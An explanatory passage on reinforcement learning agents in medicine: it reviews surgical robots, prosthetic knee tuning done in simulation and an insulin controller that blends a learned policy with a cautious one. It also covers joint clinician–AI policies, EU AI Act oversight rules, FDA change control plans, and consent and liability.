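*Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that proposed plans for the operator to choose from and joined sections of bowel in living pigs. The robot relied on engineered planning and did not learn by trial and error. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy in a simulator, then transferred it to a robot without further training. As Yee and colleagues describe the live-animal test,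 the robot held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips, but did not cut with electric current. Trial and error took place in the simulator, so the animal was not exposed to an untrained agent.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviews 220 studies published up to March 2026, including work on imitation. The review found no report of reinforcement learning operating autonomously inside a living human. Fewer than 3 per cent of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation. In seven studies that tested the same task in simulation and on a real robot, the success rate on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. A policy that looks safe in simulation may therefore need human supervision most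 when it is first used on a real robot.

### Tuning a leg while someone wears it

Patients have taken part directly in reinforcement learning for artificial legs. The agent usually adjusts the joint's settings, and an ordinary controller turns them into torque. A bad adjustment can still make the wearer stumble, but it acts through a familiar controller with a limited range.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, divided each step into four phases, each with its own stiffness, damping and resting angle. In each phase, the agent received the differences between the knee's peak angle and timing and their targets, and changed the three settings to reduce them. In tests with people, the method tuned the knee faster than earlier methods, and its learned policies also worked for other users and tasks. If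 an adjustment goes badly, a conservative action is to return to settings that have already worked, which keeps the wearer supported.

Tuning more settings takes more trials, and in each trial a person walks on a prosthetic leg that may be badly tuned. Le, Posh and colleagues (2026), in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*, moved most of this learning into a simulator. Three people with above-knee amputations each walked on a treadmill for three minutes at 0.8 m/s. The simulator replayed their recorded hip movements and, with small corrections, the forces from the ground. The agent then adjusted stiffness, damping and resting angle at both the knee and the ankle. Each of these six settings varied smoothly while the foot was on the ground, following a curve defined by four coefficients, so the agent had 24 coefficients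 to tune.

The training took 16 to 29 hours of computation and spared each participant an estimated 15 to 26 hours of walking. A prosthetist assessed only the three to five best candidates on the real leg, in about three minutes. The learned settings improved the reward by 42 to 59 per cent over the general-purpose controller. When the agent instead started from that controller and learned directly on the wearer, the result got worse for two of the three participants.

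This is good evidence for practising in simulation first, though it comes from only three people walking on level ground at one speed. The reward measured how closely the joints followed the movements of people without amputations. It did not include stumbles or comfort, and a wearer may have good reasons to walk differently. The simulator also relies on the hip moving much as before when the leg's settings change. That was true in these tests but might not be on stairs, or after the wearer has had a month to adapt.

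Human tuning has drawbacks too. Le and colleagues cite a manual method that takes about 20 minutes and puts the wearer through 8 to 13 rounds of imperfect settings. The wearer is unusually well placed to supervise because they can feel a knee giving way before anyone watching could see it. But they may still be unable to stop a fall, because pressing a button doesn't restore their balance.

### Learning beside a cautious insulin controller

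Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, paired a learning agent with a cautious controller for insulin dosing. In their method, RL-AR, the controller is a program, not a human. It uses an estimated model of the patient to plan several doses ahead within limits on glucose, proposes the first dose, and then plans again. As in AutoSafe, the patient receives a weighted average of the controller's dose and the agent's. The weight $\beta$ on the controller's dose starts close to 1 in every state. If the controller proposes 1 unit and an untrained agent proposes 5, a weight of 0.95 gives 1.2 units. With experience, a second network lowers the weight in states where the agent's doses seem to earn a higher return.

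Tian and colleagues tested this on simulated patients. One simulation used only insulin. The other added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and had 12 internal variables, 11 of them hidden from the agent. The table shows the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes. A failure means glucose crossed a safety limit.

| Method | Insulin only | Insulin and glucagon |
|---|---|---|
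| RL-AR | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious controller alone | 0 | 0 |
| Soft actor-critic | 19.0 | 59.4 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 8.0 | 72.4 |

By the end of training, RL-AR also controlled glucose better than the cautious controller alone. However, its safety depends on the patient resembling the model. Failures appeared when two parameters of the simulated patient were both at or below three-eighths of their assumed values, and in the most extreme cases all 100 episodes failed. The cautious controller caused these failures because it planned using the assumed values, so giving it more weight could not help.

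The cautious controller's weight also depends on the expected return, not on how close the patient's glucose is to a dangerous level. In theory, the weight falls to zero once the agent has learned the best policy, so the cautious controller no longer affects the dose. The theorems cover return and convergence but do not limit the chance of dangerously low glucose. A real pump would need a fixed maximum dose and an automatic stop outside the blend. A human could add information that the model lacks, such as that the patient is confused and sweating even though the sensor shows a normal level.

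### When a clinician changes the advice

Many medical agents only recommend a treatment, and a doctor or nurse decides whether to give it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore the advice, which creates a joint human–AI policy. This joint policy is the executed policy, and it determines the patient's outcome.

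Suppose the agent recommends dose $a$ with probability density $\pi(a \mid s)$ and the clinician accepts it with probability $q(s,a)$. After rejecting a dose $a'$, the clinician chooses another according to $\pi_c(a \mid s,a')$. The patient then receives doses according to

$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a \mid s) = q(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \int \bigl(1-q(s,a')\bigr)\,\pi(a' \mid s)\,\pi_c(a \mid s,a')\,da'.$$

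A trial of this arrangement measures the agent and the clinicians together. In a hypothetical trial, an agent issues 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are harmful. Attentive clinicians stop 90 of the harmful ones, so 10 reach patients. In a busier hospital, clinicians might stop only 50, so 50 would reach patients even though the agent is the same. The joint policy would also change if the agent were retrained on the clinicians' choices, or if a new screen made it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it.

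Zhao arranges the evidence for such agents in six steps. Developers first check whether the decision problem makes clinical sense, then whether past records can support a comparison. They estimate the policy's value from those records and test how it holds up under plausible changes. They then run prospective studies in real use and monitor the system for as long as it runs. A high score on past records is only an early result, because doctors may have treated the sickest patients differently for reasons that the records don't contain.

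In a silent trial, a kind of prospective study, the agent makes recommendations that do not affect care. Researchers can measure how often the agent and the clinicians disagree, but not how clinicians would respond to the advice or how following it would have affected the patient. To study the joint policy, researchers have to record how the system presented its advice, how long the clinician took to respond and whether they overrode it. Zhao also warns against expressing absolute prohibitions only as large penalties, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

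How much evidence an agent needs depends partly on whether a mistake can be undone. A badly timed exercise reminder does little harm, and a prosthetist can restore a prosthetic knee's old settings, but a cut through the wrong duct is irreversible.

### What regulators require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a button or similar means. The article also mentions automation bias. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

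A stop button on a powered leg can't simply cut the power while the wearer is standing on the leg, because that would not leave it in "a safe state". An engineer has to work out a safe way to halt the leg during each part of the step. The article doesn't set a reaction time, so a manufacturer still has to show that a person could intervene before harm occurs.

The Act generally counts AI as high-risk when it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess. The version adopted in 2024 applies Article 14 to these devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date in the current Act may be later.

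The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14 for medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a device's controls, alarms and instructions when reviewing it. In 2022, Congress created the predetermined change control plan for devices that change after approval. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 covers automatic changes and changes that differ between patients.

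A powered knee that keeps tuning itself could fit such a plan if the manufacturer specified the allowed range for each setting and the tests that a new setting must pass. An agent that could learn new ways of moving would be much harder to cover in a plan, because nobody could describe the changes beforehand.

The rules for existing products apply mostly to machines with little autonomy. Shahid and colleagues cite a review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86 per cent only assisted the surgeon, and 6 per cent could propose a plan and carry it out once a human had approved it.

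### Consent and responsibility

When an agent explores on a patient, the patient bears the risk. People who agree to this need to know that the machine will try settings other than its current best estimate, which limits apply, who can stop it, and what happens if they withdraw. Someone with a prosthetic leg could keep the last settings that worked, but a patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw halfway through an operation, so the surgeon has to be free to end the experiment on their behalf. Patients also need to know if their data will be used to train a machine for other patients.

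Consent does not transfer the blame for negligence to the patient. FDA rules for clinical studies forbid consent forms that make participants give up their legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence.

When a takeover fails, responsibility should depend on whether the supervisor had a realistic chance to succeed. A surgeon who ignores a clear warning for ten seconds has failed at the task. If the robot cuts a vessel 0.3 seconds after the first sign of trouble, no surgeon could have prevented it, and the fault lies with whoever designed or approved a system that relied on a surgeon to do so. A hospital may be responsible if it gave one person three robots to watch. Several of these failures can occur together, as in the Tempe crash, and blaming only the last person who could have acted leaves the other failures uncorrected.

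The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer may therefore be liable for harm caused by behaviour learned after sale. To settle such cases, investigators need a record of who or what controlled the machine at each moment, what the supervisor could see, and when the machine requested help.
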